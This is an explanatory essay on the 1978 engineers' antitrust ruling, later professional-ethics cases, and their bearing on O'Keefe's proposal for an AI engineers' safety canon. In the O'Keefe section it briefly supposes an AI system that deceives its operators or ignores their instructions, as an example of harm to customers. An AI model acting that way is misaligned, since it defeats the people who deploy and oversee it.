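# National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States and the Antitrust Limits on AI Safety Agreements

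## Why did the Supreme Court reject the engineers' safety defence?

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a leading U.S. Supreme Court decision in antitrust law, the body of law that protects competition between businesses. The Society's code of ethics barred members from competing for work on price. The Society defended this rule as a safety measure, arguing that engineers who win jobs by bidding low do careless work that kills people. The Court struck the rule down without deciding whether that was true. Since 2020, the ruling has come up in debates about whether AI companies may agree with each other not to build unsafe systems.

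The Court ruled that competitors may not agree to compete less on the ground that competition makes them careless. Its reasons would apply just as well to carmakers or drug companies.

### The ban and the lawsuit

The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who designed bridges, airports, factories and office buildings. Under section 11(c) of its code, adopted in July 1964, members could not "solicit or submit engineering proposals on the basis of competitive bidding". Bidding included any estimate, spoken or written, in dollars, in man-days or as a percentage of construction cost, that would let a client compare engineers on price before choosing one. If a client insisted on such an estimate, the engineer had to try to get the procedure changed and withdraw if that failed.

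So clients chose engineers on reputation. In *United States v. National Society of Professional Engineers*, Judge John Lewis Smith (1974) described how a client picked the engineer whose background looked best for the job, discussed the scope of the work, and only then talked about the fee. If they could not agree, the client dropped that engineer and started again with another. The ethics board of the Society (NSPE) said openly that the procedure was meant to keep clients from comparing engineers on price.

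Smith's findings make it hard to accept the Society's claim that it only preached this rule and never enforced it. In 1970 the Defense Department wanted to try a "two envelope" procedure for one year in two construction districts. Officials would rank the technical proposals before opening the price estimates, then decide whether price should change the ranking. The Society and its allies told their members that this was unethical, and the department got no price proposals. A year later a West Virginia airport authority balked at a $500,000 fee from the first firm it had selected and asked five well-qualified firms for prices. A Society official sent all five a telegram urging any that had bid to withdraw, and one did. The job went to a firm that had offered to do it for at most $300,000.

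The Justice Department sued in December 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but argued that its ban on competitive bidding was reasonable for two reasons. First, an efficient design is expensive to work out, so an engineer under pressure to cut fees would specify a wasteful structure, and the client would lose more on construction than it saved on engineering. Second, bidding would give the work to the lowest bidder regardless of skill, which would endanger public safety.

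The Society made a serious case for the second ground. Its *Brief for Petitioner* (Loevinger and Michaelson, 1977) relied heavily on evidence from the head of a company that insured sixty to seventy percent of the country's professional engineers. There had been 17,500 claims of engineering error between 1957 and 1973, about 15 percent of all claims involved death or injury, and the company now refused to cover projects on which engineers had bid. The brief also listed disasters that witnesses had blamed on bidding or fee cutting, including the collapses of the Silver Bridge and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

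The government thought this evidence proved much less than it seemed to. At oral argument in January 1978, its lawyer, Howard Shapiro, told the justices that when the Society's engineers were asked on cross-examination for cases in which price competition had impaired safety, they offered none. One of the Society's examples was a building that fell at Bailey's Crossroads. According to Shapiro, the insurance witness had himself blamed a construction error, the early removal of supports, and as far as Shapiro knew, the trial evidence did not show whether the engineers had competed for the job. The insurer's totals have a similar weakness because they count claims on all jobs, however the engineer won them. The refusal to insure is better evidence because the company had its own money at stake.

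No court ever decided whether bidding had led to dangerous work. Smith made no finding on the question because he regarded the ban as a form of price fixing, which he considered illegal whatever its motive. The court of appeals agreed that the ban was unlawful "without regard to claimed or possible benefits". In *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, Loevinger and Michaelson (1978) complained with some justice that the government had persuaded two courts that the safety evidence was irrelevant and was now telling a third that there was no objective evidence of danger. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the lower courts should have considered the safety evidence.

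### What the rule of reason counts as a reason

The government relied on Section 1 of the federal Sherman Act of 1890, which makes illegal "every" contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court observed that this "cannot mean what it says", because every contract restrains somebody. For example, a farmer who promises the whole harvest to one mill can no longer sell it to another. Courts therefore read Section 1 as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, which they identify using a test called the rule of reason.

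The Society misread the name "Rule of Reason" as allowing any reasonable argument for a restraint. The Court explained the test with an English case of 1711, *Mitchel v. Reynolds*. The seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time in the area where the bakery had traded. The promise deprived the public of a possible second baker, but the English court upheld it because it was good for trade in the long run. Few people would pay a good price for a bakery if its old owner could open next door a week later, and people who know they can sell a business have more reason to build one up. This defence of the promise concerned its effect on trade and didn't depend on any claim that bread is safer when bakers have no rivals.

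In a defence like the bakery's, which lawyers call a procompetitive justification, the defendant argues that the restraint makes the market work better for its customers. Under the rule of reason, a court studies the particular business, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it, then decides whether the restraint on balance promotes or suppresses competition. Courts condemn some types of agreement, such as price fixing between competitors, without this study because the harm to competition is so plain. Lawyers call these agreements illegal per se.

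The Court held that the rule of reason does not admit every argument in favour of an agreement. Like the per se rule, it is a way of judging what the agreement does to competition. A court applying either test is not "to decide whether a policy favoring competition is in the public interest", because Congress had already decided that in 1890. A group of firms that believes its industry is special, and would serve the public better with less competition, has to ask Congress for an exemption. Farm cooperatives, insurers, newspapers and the railways had all obtained some form of exemption.

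This made the long dispute over whether the ban was per se illegal nearly irrelevant. The lower courts had called the ban price fixing and per se illegal. The Supreme Court said more cautiously that it was "not price fixing as such", but that no elaborate study of the industry was needed to see that it was anticompetitive. The Court then judged the safety defence under the rule of reason, the test the Society had been asking for since 1974, and the defence still failed.

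### Why danger made no difference

The Court began with the defence's premise that engineers who bid against each other will bid too low and then skimp on the work. A ban on bidding prevents this only if it keeps fees higher than they would otherwise be, because engineers would be just as tempted to skimp if fees fell as far without bidding. So the safety benefit depended on the effect that the Sherman Act exists to prevent, and the Court thought the defence confirmed the government's case. Smith's findings fit this reading. The code let engineers show clients a recommended fee schedule and forbade them to work below the accepted fee level in their area, and the Society's ethics board treated a competitive discount off the schedule as unethical. A member of the Society's committee on bidding had warned colleagues in a speech that price competition could only lower fees.

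The Society answered that the ban only changed when clients could bargain. Once they had chosen an engineer, they could bargain as hard as they liked and could walk away. The Court replied that a client bargaining with one engineer is in a different position from a client with several engineers competing for the job.

The Court also rejected the claim that safety should be treated separately from price. The Sherman Act rests on Congress's judgment that competition improves "all elements of a bargain", which the Court said include quality, service, safety and durability. There may be exceptions, but the law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad", so a defendant may not try to prove that its industry is one of them.

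The claim that competition favours safety is the part of this reasoning most open to attack. Buyers have reason to demand safety when they can judge it and will suffer without it, but the people who drive over a bridge did not choose the engineer, and the public body that did may not find out for twenty years whether it chose well. The Court did not deny this. It accepted that defective products injure "the public at large", but held that judges cannot protect the public by "conferring monopoly privileges on the manufacturers".

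The Court also worried about where an exception would stop. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if badly made, and the Court thought that exempting dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute. Justice John Paul Stevens, who went on to write the opinion, had pressed the Society's lawyer, Lee Loevinger, on this at oral argument. Stevens asked whether the law should permit anticompetitive agreements where the product is very dangerous or where the sellers are a professional society. Loevinger replied that the ban was not anticompetitive. Stevens said that, in that case, the danger of buildings collapsing was irrelevant. A justice also asked whether computer makers could make similar arrangements if their customers did not understand computers. Loevinger said that engineering was different because nobody can specify in advance what the client needs.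 That may well be right, but the argument rests on how hard engineering services are to buy rather than on danger.

Loevinger had drawn a better distinction earlier in the argument. Manufacturers can build and test a prototype before the public uses the product, but nobody can do that with a bridge. For this reason, the Society allowed bidding on research and development work, which produces a prototype. The Court's opinion does not address this distinction, and most of the dangerous goods it lists can be tested first. Under the Court's reasoning, though, the distinction would have changed nothing, because any exception for untestable products would have to come from Congress. The Society had also weakened its safety defence by allowing members, for a time, to bid on work in foreign countries that required bidding. It is hard to see why bidding would pose less risk to buildings there.

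It also did not help the engineers that theirs is a learned profession, an occupation like law or medicine that requires advanced training and has traditionally set its own ethical rules. Three years earlier, the Court had suggested in a footnote that professions might sometimes deserve different treatment, but it now refused to read that footnote as a broad exemption. At trial, Smith had more bluntly called it "a dangerous form of elitism" to grant exemptions according to how much education a job requires.

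### What engineers and their clients could still do

"The Sherman Act does not require competitive bidding", the Supreme Court wrote, and the Society later quoted the sentence to its members. A client who thinks cheap engineering is a false economy may ignore price, and an engineer may refuse to name a fee before understanding the job. The Court thought both decisions might be perfectly reasonable, and said that antitrust law does not prohibit them. It condemned the engineers' agreement because an agreement among competitors takes the choice away from every client at once, including the sophisticated client with a simple project who knows exactly what to ask for.

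Misunderstanding on this point was common. Two years later, in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, Quinn (1980) was still explaining to fellow engineers that the ruling only stopped the Society from forbidding bids.

The freedom to act alone is of limited use to a conscientious engineer, because engineers who refuse to bid lose work to those who do. If the Society was right about the effects of bidding, that work goes to people who will do it badly. The collective rule was meant to prevent this. The Court's distinction between individual choice and collective restraint does not solve the problem, and the Court did not claim that it does, leaving the solution to clients and legislators.

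The Society thought Congress had already endorsed its position. In October 1972, two months before the government sued, Congress had passed the Brooks Act, which the Society and its allies had lobbied for. The Act tells federal agencies to hire architects and engineers in almost exactly the way the Society's code prescribed. The agency negotiates with the best-qualified firm and turns to the second only if those talks fail. The Society did not see how a method that Congress required for federal buildings could be unreasonable when engineers followed it elsewhere. At oral argument, one justice asked Shapiro whether the government could really "ride both horses".

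Shapiro said the Society's ban could be unlawful even though the Brooks Act has the federal government choose engineers without price competition, and the Court agreed. The Act sets out how one very large customer wants to buy. It contains no exemption from the antitrust laws, and one customer's decision to forgo price competition does not entitle sellers to impose that decision on every other customer. Smith had similarly found that statutes in 16 states prohibiting fee bidding by engineers did not protect the Society, because its rule was private and nationwide, and no state had ordered or supervised it.

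The Society could still lobby for such laws, and the government conceded that nothing in the judgment kept it from trying to influence public officials. The Society could not treat every bid as deceptive, but a narrower rule was possible. The Court called professional deception "a proper subject of an ethical canon" (a rule in a profession's code of ethics), and it approved the court of appeals' suggestion that the Society could ask for a change to the order if it wanted a guideline aimed specifically at deceptively low bids.

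### The injunction and the separate opinions

The order against the Society covered more than section 11(c). It also barred the Society from issuing any official position "stating or implying that competitive bidding is unethical". The Society objected that this violated its First Amendment right to free speech. The Court rejected the objection, holding that the order was a reasonable way to undo the consequences of the illegal conduct. An injunction against price fixing also limits what business people may say to each other about prices, and a court that has found a violation may prohibit other ways of achieving the same result. The court of appeals had already removed the only provision that compelled the Society to speak, which required it to state that it did not consider competitive bidding unethical.

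A federal court ended the order in August 2018 at the Justice Department's request, through an *Order Terminating Final Judgments* (2018) that covered a batch of old antitrust cases. Ending the order did not affect the precedent set by the Supreme Court's decision.

All eight justices who took part agreed that the ban broke the law, but they split on other questions. William Brennan did not take part. Potter Stewart, Byron White, Thurgood Marshall and Lewis Powell joined Stevens's opinion in full. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed about the violation but dissented from the speech restriction. He wrote that the Society had a right to publish its view that bidding is unethical, and that a court could not take that right away "under the cloak of remedial judicial action".

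Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, agreed with the result and the injunction but did not join the part of the opinion on the rule of reason. Blackmun thought the case was easier than the majority had made it, because the ban was "grossly overbroad" even if a court could count better engineering as a benefit. At oral argument, White had asked Loevinger about a client who meets with two engineers together, talks to them until both understand the job, and asks each to write a proposal. Loevinger admitted that the rule forbade this. Both engineers would understand the job before bidding, so the ban was suppressing price comparison even where its own rationale did not apply.

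That would have been enough to decide the case, and it would have left open, as Blackmun wanted, whether a profession could ever defend a rule on grounds other than its effect on competition. A medical association that sets minimum standards of competence reduces the number of doctors, and a bar association that limits how lawyers advertise may reduce price competition. Such rules might restrict competition appreciably and still be important to the proper running of a profession. Blackmun was "not at all certain" that the majority had left enough "elbowroom" for them.

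## What safety rules may a profession still adopt?

Courts have worked out case by case which rules a profession may adopt. Most of the cases involved dentists, doctors or the committees that write technical standards.

### Two footnotes

The idea that professions might deserve more lenient antitrust treatment comes from a case about lawyers' fees for title examinations. In 1971 a couple buying a home in Fairfax County, Virginia, needed a lawyer to examine the title. The lawyer they approached quoted the fee in the county bar association's schedule, one percent of the property's value. They wrote to 36 other lawyers, and none of the 19 who replied offered to charge less. The Virginia State Bar had warned that habitually charging less than such a schedule raised a presumption of misconduct.

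The county bar argued that the Sherman Act did not apply to learned professions because their goal is to serve the community rather than to make money. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that the bar's fee schedule was price fixing. The Court reasoned that selling a title examination is commerce, and it found no sign that Congress had meant to exempt the professions. It noted that the State Bar's 1962 report on fees opened with the complaint that lawyers were "committing economic suicide as a profession".

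In footnote 17 of the opinion, however, the Court said it would be "unrealistic" to treat professions as interchangeable with other businesses. It added, without giving an example, that their "public service aspect" might lead a court to allow a practice it would condemn elsewhere.

The engineers relied heavily on this footnote and lost, but the Supreme Court kept part of the idea. It said that ethical norms "may serve to regulate and promote" competition in professional services, and that such norms can pass the rule of reason. In footnote 22 of the engineers' case, the Court noted that courts had upheld safety-related limits on how sellers market a product when the limits had no anticompetitive effect and were "reasonably ancillary" (secondary) to the seller's main purpose of protecting the public from harm or itself from liability. It cited a 1970 appeals ruling in favour of Wella, a hair-product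 maker that had stopped a wholesaler from selling its professional products to the public.

This footnote is of little help to competitors. Wella was a single manufacturer that controlled its own distribution and had no agreement with its rivals. Also, a rule with no anticompetitive effect hardly needs a safety justification.

### What buyers know

In the 1970s dental insurers tried to limit costs by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment, and they asked dentists for x-rays to check what patients needed. Indiana's dental association organised dentists to refuse. When the association became less enthusiastic for fear of antitrust liability, fewer than a hundred dentists formed the Indiana Federation of Dentists to continue the refusal. They called it a union, hoping the label would protect them, and forbade members to send x-rays with insurance claims. The Federation enlisted nearly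 all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette, and insurers there could not get the x-rays they wanted.

The Federation defended its rule as a way to protect quality of care. It argued that an x-ray alone is a poor basis for diagnosis, so insurers who relied on x-rays would refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. A unanimous Supreme Court ruled against it in *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). The Court declined to call the rule illegal per se, saying that it had been slow to condemn professional associations' rules that way, but found the rule of reason easy to apply. Rival dentists had agreed to withhold something their customers wanted. Like the engineers, they argued that informed customers would make "unwise and even dangerous choices". The Court thought that if x-rays really were useless to insurers, the insurers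 would soon stop asking for them.

The defence was also weak on its facts. The Federation identified no patient harmed by an insurer's decision, and only a licensed dentist working for the insurer could reject a claim on the basis of an x-ray. The Court added that insurers compete for customers and so have reason to care about the quality of treatment. In a passage quoted in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe 2021), Einer Elhauge and Damien Geradin find this last point debatable, since an insurer can also profit by misusing x-rays to deny good claims. They suggest that the case might have come out differently if insurers had not used dentists to make the decisions.

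The Federation also claimed that insurers' staff were practising dentistry without a licence. The Court replied that even if a practice is unlawful, that alone does not justify competitors in colluding to stop it.

Lawyers call this abbreviated review a "quick look". A court uses it for restraints that are not illegal per se but whose harm is obvious to anyone with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics", as the Supreme Court put it in *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999). The plaintiff does not have to produce a detailed market study, and the defendants lose unless they show some benefit to competition. Under the full rule of reason, the plaintiff has to prove the harm first, so the choice of review can decide a case.

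The California Dental Association had about 19,000 members, including three-quarters of the state's practising dentists. Its code prohibited only false or misleading advertising, but the association read the prohibition broadly. Dentists could not advertise prices "as low as" some figure, and they could call their fees low only if they had data to prove it. Anyone advertising a discount had to state the regular fee. The association considered claims about quality likely to mislead because nobody could measure or verify them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, held that these rules suppressed truthful advertising, and an appeals court upheld its decision using quick-look analysis.

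The Supreme Court decided that a quick look was not enough. Justice David Souter relied on information asymmetry, a market failure in which sellers know much more than buyers about the quality of what they sell. Patients can seldom judge dentistry, even afterwards, because a filling may fail through the dentist's poor work or because the patient bit on "a very tough walnut". Souter cited George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", which explains how dishonest sellers can drive out honest ones when buyers cannot tell them apart. If patients learn that discount advertisements are often misleading, they may distrust them all, and an honest dentist with low fees loses a way to attract patients. Rules that make advertisements exact and checkable could therefore strengthen competition.

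Souter did not find that the association's rules had done this. He wrote that the theory "may or may not be correct" but was plausible enough that the FTC could not dismiss it without a closer look. Four justices disagreed, including Stevens, who had written the opinion in the engineers' case. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for them that an agreement to restrict truthful advertising of price and quality is anticompetitive on its face, so the dentists should have had to justify it.

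Both groups of dentists argued that patients would suffer from information they could not properly interpret. The Indiana dentists withheld x-rays that customers had asked for, while the California dentists limited what they said in their own advertisements. The distinction is fairly thin, since a ban on quality claims also keeps information from patients. But it matters because a court can believe that buyers learn more from fewer, more reliable advertisements, while it is much harder to believe that an insurer learns more by not seeing an x-ray.

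The California dentists eventually won. In *California Dental Assoc. v. FTC* (2000), Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall concluded for the appeals court that the FTC had failed to prove the dentists' restrictions anticompetitive, and told the agency to drop the case. The FTC did so in its *Order Returning Matter to Adjudication and Dismissing Complaint* (2001), but said in a statement that it would still act against association rules where it could prove that they were likely to harm competition. Because the dentists won on the FTC's lack of proof, they never had to show that their rules had helped patients.

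### Who writes the safety standard

Professions also write technical standards, and courts have been fairly lenient toward these in antitrust cases, even though every standard excludes something. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court described agreement on a product standard as "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". A firm that dominates a market can use such an agreement against a newcomer.

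This had already happened in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code that most states had written into law. One provision called for a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler's water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until Hydrolevel, a small competitor, began selling one with a time delay and won over an important customer.

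A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped plan a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would comply. The chairman then drafted ASME's reply, which implied that such a device was dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to turn customers against Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, although it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court reasoned that the two men could do this damage only because they spoke with ASME's authority, and that a standards body that has to pay for such abuses will take more care to prevent them.

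The steel conduit makers in *Allied Tube* used a cruder method and packed a vote with their own recruits. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes an electrical code that many governments adopt almost unchanged. In 1980 its members voted on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. There was a scientific basis for concern that the plastic might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. Plastic conduit also threatened the steel conduit makers' business, and they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit maker, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. Group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

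The jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. The jury still found the company liable and awarded $3.8 million, which the law triples. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings under three stories in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987.

Allied Tube argued to the Supreme Court that its real aim was to influence the governments that adopt the code. Lobbying is immune from antitrust law, even when competitors lobby together to hurt a rival. The Court refused to extend this immunity to a company that had packed a private vote, and let the verdict against it stand. Steel makers could still argue against plastic before a neutral committee or lobby legislators directly.

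The Court's most useful remarks about safety standards came outside this holding. It said that standards can have "significant procompetitive advantages" when they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and the procedure prevents members with a stake in the outcome from biasing the process. Most lower courts therefore judged standards under the rule of reason. The Court added in a footnote that competitors who jointly enforce a standard face more rigorous scrutiny than those who only agree on one. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that people who help write safety codes would now risk antitrust liability for doing so.

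### The doctors and the chiropractors

The American Medical Association (AMA) had a canon that a physician should practise "a method of healing founded on a scientific basis" and should not voluntarily associate professionally with anyone who did not. The AMA applied it to chiropractors. Chester Wilk and several other chiropractors sued in 1976, alleging a conspiracy to eliminate their profession. A jury sided with the AMA, but in 1983 a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, ordered a new trial because the jury instructions were faulty.

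The appeals court did not think the canon illegal per se. The AMA said it was unwilling to risk patients' lives by working with people who did not respect scientific method, and the court, in a passage that O'Keefe quotes, thought this raised "questions of sufficient delicacy and novelty at least to escape per se treatment". It then went further and created what became known as the patient care defence. If the chiropractors proved that the boycott had harmed competition, the AMA could still win by showing all of the following:

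- it was genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of doctors' own patients;
- the concern was objectively reasonable;
- the concern was the dominant motive for the canon and for the steps taken to carry it out;
- no approach less restrictive of competition would have adequately met the concern.

The court expressly excluded a general concern for public health from the defence. Doctors could not justify restricting competition from chiropractors by citing worries about people who were not their patients, however sincere and well informed those worries were. This limit follows from the engineers' case. The rest of the defence is harder to derive from that case, because better care for a doctor's own patients is not in itself a benefit to competition.

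Judge Susan Getzendanner held the second trial without a jury and ruled against the AMA in 1987. The AMA proved that its concern was genuine and was its dominant motive, but not that the concern had been reasonable throughout the boycott, which Getzendanner dated from 1966 to 1980. Witnesses on both sides had testified that some chiropractic treatment worked, and the AMA knew that chiropractic had begun to change in the early 1970s. The AMA also failed to show that less restrictive means were inadequate, because it offered no evidence that it had tried public education without success or could not afford it. Getzendanner declined to decide whether chiropractic was scientifically valid, which was the question doctors cared about most.

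The Seventh Circuit affirmed in 1990. By then the AMA was also arguing that the boycott had helped consumers by showing them how chiropractors differed from physicians. The court approved of the goal of informing the market but noted the finding that the AMA had meant to destroy a competitor. It cited the engineers' case in saying that public safety was not enough to justify eliminating competition. The AMA got into trouble over the half of the canon that told doctors to shun other practitioners. The duty to practise scientifically would have been much easier to defend because it only bound doctors in their own work.

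### Social purposes and the limits of a hearing

In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a unanimous Supreme Court confirmed that this line of cases creates no general exception for restraints that serve a good cause. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs college sports, limited what universities could give their athletes. It asked for lenient treatment partly because its members exist to educate students rather than to make money. The Court replied that it had regularly refused such requests from defendants who said their restraints served important social objectives, and cited the engineers' case as an example. It said the NCAA could take its argument to Congress.

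The NCAA also argued that fans value college sport because the players are amateurs. The lower courts gave some weight to this claim about what customers want. But the NCAA lost on the limits at issue in the Supreme Court, those on education-related benefits, because looser rules would still have kept college sport distinct from the professional game.

A profession can therefore expect a court to weigh the evidence for a rule that helps buyers judge what they are getting or that defines sound work, especially if experts with nothing to gain wrote it. It cannot expect this for a rule that protects the public by suppressing competition. Even a rule that gets a full review may lose, sometimes because the court then rejects the argument that earned the review. *Rethinking the Rule of Reason* (1984), a student note in the *Duke Law Journal*, cites the National Football League's draft, which assigned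 each college player to a single team. An appeals court spared the draft from per se condemnation partly because it kept teams evenly matched. The court then struck it down under the rule of reason because keeping teams evenly matched does not promote economic competition.

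## How does O'Keefe apply these cases to AI engineers?

In July 2020, Cullen O'Keefe posted a short paper, *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation*, on whether AI engineers could lawfully agree not to build unsafe systems. LawAI, a legal research organisation, reissued it as a working paper in September 2021. O'Keefe suggests that a professional body for AI engineers could include the agreement in its code of ethics as a canon that binds its members.

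O'Keefe says only that there is a "colorable argument", meaning one that a lawyer could plausibly make, that a court would judge the canon under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. O'Keefe does not claim that the canon would survive that review or be legal.

Getting the review would still help the engineers a good deal, probably more than O'Keefe suggests. The paper puts the burden on the engineers to prove that the canon's benefits to competition outweigh its harms, but the burden falls first on the plaintiff, which is how the California dentists won.

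### The argument that lost in 1978

The main obstacle is the ruling against the engineers' bidding ban. Many people who worry about AI argue that companies racing to build the most capable systems will spend too little on safety, and should therefore agree not to race. In footnote 10, O'Keefe notes the "close analogy" between this argument and the Society's defence of its ban, since both call for competitors to compete less so that they take more care. The Supreme Court refused to consider that defence from the engineers, and nothing in its reasoning suggests it would be more willing to consider it from AI developers. O'Keefe therefore needs a justification for the canon that does not rely on the claim that competition causes carelessness.

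A slip in the paper makes this obstacle look smaller than it is. O'Keefe writes that the U.S. Supreme Court held the ban to be "illegal price-fixing", but the Court said it was "not price-fixing as such". If the ban had been plain price-fixing, AI engineers could answer that their canon doesn't restrict prices. But the Court rejected the safety defence under the rule of reason, so the same defence would fail even for a canon that doesn't mention price.

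### A professional body

O'Keefe draws three conditions for rule-of-reason review from the cases. The rule must be adopted by a professional body, must not directly affect price or the level of output, and must be meant to correct a market failure.

The Supreme Court called engineering a learned profession in 1978, and O'Keefe sees no reason why computer engineers should not meet this first condition. But nobody needs a licence to build AI, and no single body represents the people who do. Schneier (2024) points out in *Licensing AI Engineers* that the debate over licensing software engineers is decades old. Sharma (2025) proposes that AI engineers should need a licence, standardised training and proof of competence, and should face discipline from their peers. These requirements are already standard in medicine but not in AI engineering.

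The best reply is that the Court did not treat a licence as essential. It called engineering a learned profession even though only about 325,000 of the over 750,000 graduate engineers it counted in the United States were registered. Being called a learned profession also did not help the Society, so AI engineers may not lose much by lacking the label. The Court's favourable remarks about safety standards in *Allied Tube* concerned an association that was not a profession.

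The lack of a dominant body is a bigger problem in practice than in law. Expulsion from a voluntary society means little to an engineer who keeps the same job. A society that could keep non-members out of AI work could easily enforce its canon, but courts distrust that kind of power. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a recent article on self-regulation, calls antitrust the "central limiting doctrine" for such private bodies.

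### Price and output

O'Keefe argues that the canon meets the second condition because it only stops engineers from making a defective product. This is surprising, since a ban on making a product limits its output completely. O'Keefe's own summary lists refusals to produce certain products among the agreements that are usually illegal per se.

In footnote 29, O'Keefe takes "level of output" to mean a level above zero. Competitors who cut production from 100 units to 80 can charge more for the 80, but if they make none, they have nothing to sell at the higher price. This distinction depends partly on O'Keefe's editing of the condition, which comes from a textbook by Einer Elhauge and Damien Geradin. They wrote of direct restraints on "price or output", and O'Keefe inserted "level of" in brackets.

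The footnote's reasoning holds for a product that stands alone, but AI companies sell a range of systems. If their engineers all refuse to build the next generation, the companies keep selling the current one, with less need to cut its price or improve it. Refusing to make one product can therefore raise the price of another. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, counts agreements to limit production, development or availability as output restrictions.

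O'Keefe can reply that every product standard excludes some products and that most courts still apply the rule of reason to standards. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule even to the Indiana dentists' total refusal to send x-rays, though the dentists still lost. The reply is strong for a canon that excludes badly made systems and leaves members free to compete with sound ones. It is much weaker if nobody yet knows how to make a sound system, because the canon then bars the whole class of system from the market.

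O'Keefe adds that the engineers "arguably have no financial interest" in the agreement, which would count against finding it anticompetitive. Rohin Shah kept the word "arguably" when summarising O'Keefe's post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, and the claim needs that qualification. AI companies attract staff with ever-larger pay packages, and Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one engineer from Apple for more than $200 million. An engineer who holds shares in an AI company gains from any rule that protects the company from newcomers.

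The same engineer loses money if the canon keeps the company's best product off the market, and a rule is easier to believe in when it costs its authors money. A financial interest also doesn't necessarily defeat the canon, since the California dentists had one and still got a full review. Much would depend on where the canon set its limit, because a rule that stopped everyone at a level only the leading companies had reached would look like protection for those companies, whatever the engineers intended.

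### What buyers do not know

For the third condition, O'Keefe argues that AI engineers know far better than their clients whether a system is safe, so a canon against unsafe systems would protect buyers who cannot judge for themselves. This follows the Court's reasoning about the California dentists.

O'Keefe says the danger to the public is not the market failure, because it is an externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. O'Keefe reads *California Dental* as requiring that the benefits go to customers. Even correcting a market failure does not always justify an agreement. O'Keefe cites a 1941 decision in which the Supreme Court condemned dress manufacturers for boycotting shops that bought pirated designs.

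One way to separate the two kinds of harm is to ask whether a fully informed buyer would still want the product. A hospital would not buy a diagnostic system if it knew about a hidden flaw, so a canon that keeps the flawed system off the market serves the hospital. But a criminal who wants help breaking into computer networks would still want a system that provides it. Even an honest company has little reason to turn down a useful system that slightly raises the risk of a global disaster, because the company gets all the benefit of using the system and bears only a tiny part of the risk.

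This second kind of harm concerns AI safety advocates most. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the risks as catastrophic and falling largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The argument that might get O'Keefe's canon considered therefore omits the main reason for wanting the canon.

Harm to customers and harm to others overlap. A system that deceives its operators or ignores their instructions endangers the customer first, and a canon against selling it would also protect everyone else. But the engineers would have to defend the canon solely by its benefit to customers, and that benefit may be too small to justify a broad ban.

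Even that benefit is open to doubt, because many buyers of AI are large companies and governments that can test a system, hire experts or insist on seeing the developer's results before they sign. The U.S. Supreme Court objected to the bidding ban partly because it applied equally to "inexperienced and sophisticated customers". It is also unclear who O'Keefe's "clients" are. The argument has to be about the AI company's customers, because the company itself employs the engineers and presumably knows as much about the system as they do.

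Sharma offers some support, arguing that neither consumers nor regulators can look inside an AI system and tell good from bad. But Sharma also says that developers cannot explain exactly how a finished system makes its decisions. If so, seller and buyer are partly ignorant of the same things, and on those things there is no imbalance for a canon to correct. The developer does know how the company trained the system, which tests it ran and what they found, while the buyer does not, but that is a better argument for disclosure than for a ban.

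### Doctors' and engineers' codes

O'Keefe thinks the best argument for the canon is that it resembles medical canons that forbid unscientific treatment. The main support is the 1983 appeals ruling that applied the rule of reason to the American Medical Association's canon. O'Keefe also cites *Koefoot v. American College of Surgeons* (1986), in which a federal trial court said the rule of reason applies to canons that set standards of care without reference to the professionals' economic interests.

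O'Keefe's account of the chiropractors' case stops in 1983, before the AMA lost. This omission matters less than it might because an AI canon need not tell members to shun anyone. A more serious problem with the comparison is that doctors have established ways of finding out whether a treatment works, while O'Keefe declines to define "unsafe AI" because people disagree so much about what it means. If the profession cannot define its concern, a court cannot easily decide whether that concern is objectively reasonable.

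Bryan Choi, a legal scholar whose work Sharma discusses, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care, because the field is young and has not agreed on standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, which would force the field to mature. That may be right, but the field would still have to agree on standards before it could have a canon that relies on them.

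O'Keefe also draws a comparison with the engineers' current code. The Society deleted section 11(c) after the Supreme Court's decision, as NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) recounts. The code now requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". They may not sign plans that fall short of engineering standards, and must withdraw from a project if the employer insists on such plans. O'Keefe lists several rulings by the Society's ethics board that seem to restrain trade for safety. Two of them show the limits of the comparison.

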